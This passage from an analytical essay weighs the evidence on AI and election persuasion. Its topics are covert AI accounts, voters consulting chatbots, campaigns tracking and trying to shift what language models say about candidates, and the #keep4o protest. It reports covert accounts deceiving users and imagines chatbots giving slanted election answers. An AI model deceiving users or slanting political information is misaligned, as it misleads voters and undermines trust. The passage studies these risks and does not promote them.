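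This fits the argument about attention, since a propagandist with unlimited text still needs readers. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads. A widely shared post that convinced nobody could score much higher than a private conversation that changed someone's mind. The report also predates the models that beat champion debaters.

OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. It also can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Outside researchers have trouble finding AI material too. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes an archive of only 71 examples. The data available to the centre lacked the fields needed to filter for AI content.

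Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may well be right, but it is an impression rather than a measurement. Readers who spot a fake account also learn nothing about the ones they miss, and users apparently didn't notice the Zurich accounts for four months.

The possibility that a campaign succeeded unnoticed should count for little on its own, because it is compatible with almost any evidence. A campaign that changed millions of minds would need many conversations or widely read posts, and it would probably leave traces in surveys. The lack of such traces is a good reason to doubt that covert AI accounts have had a very large effect on public opinion so far. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an operation aimed at a few officials, or at voters in one district, has succeeded.

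### Chatbots that already have an audience

The argument about attention is least convincing for chatbots and search tools that people choose to consult. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1% called AI their most credible source, but a source can influence people who don't consider it the most credible.

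In the formula, the share of people who engage is much larger for these tools. If 20% of voters asked a chatbot about a race and slanted answers moved them by 2 points, the average voter would move by 0.4 points before the effect faded. That is more than twice the effect of the text campaign, even though each conversation would be a fifth as persuasive. The 2 points are an assumption, and a slant that users noticed might have no effect or make them distrust the chatbot.

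Campaigns have begun trying to influence these answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a tool that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, published in Campaigns & Elections, describes a test of Google's AI during the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. When asked what the Republican candidate, Jack Ciattarelli, would do about healthcare, the AI cited none of his pages. Its sources included two organisations that had endorsed his opponent, partly because his website was hard for AI systems to read. Voters might have received a less favourable account of his plans without anyone at Google intending to influence them.

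Kalla's experiment shows that attention alone doesn't guarantee influence. A voter who asks which candidate will lower their rent may be more open to influence than someone who comes across an unrequested argument while doing something else. But the midterm evidence doesn't measure how the answers to such questions affected votes.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows how strongly some users care about a chatbot. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and some described the removal as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. These users talked to GPT-4o and campaigned for it without being paid to, so AI can hold people's attention outside a study.

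The user protest in defence of GPT-4o is not a clear case of AI persuasion. Users could have defended the model without any prompting from it, and they had ordinary reasons to object, such as preferring its style or having built their work around it. The most upset users were also the most likely to post, so the protest doesn't show how common strong attachment was. It also saved the model for only about six months. But strongly attached users had put themselves in a position that no campaign text could create. They might welcome the chatbot's advice on money, health or politics and have little wish to doubt it.
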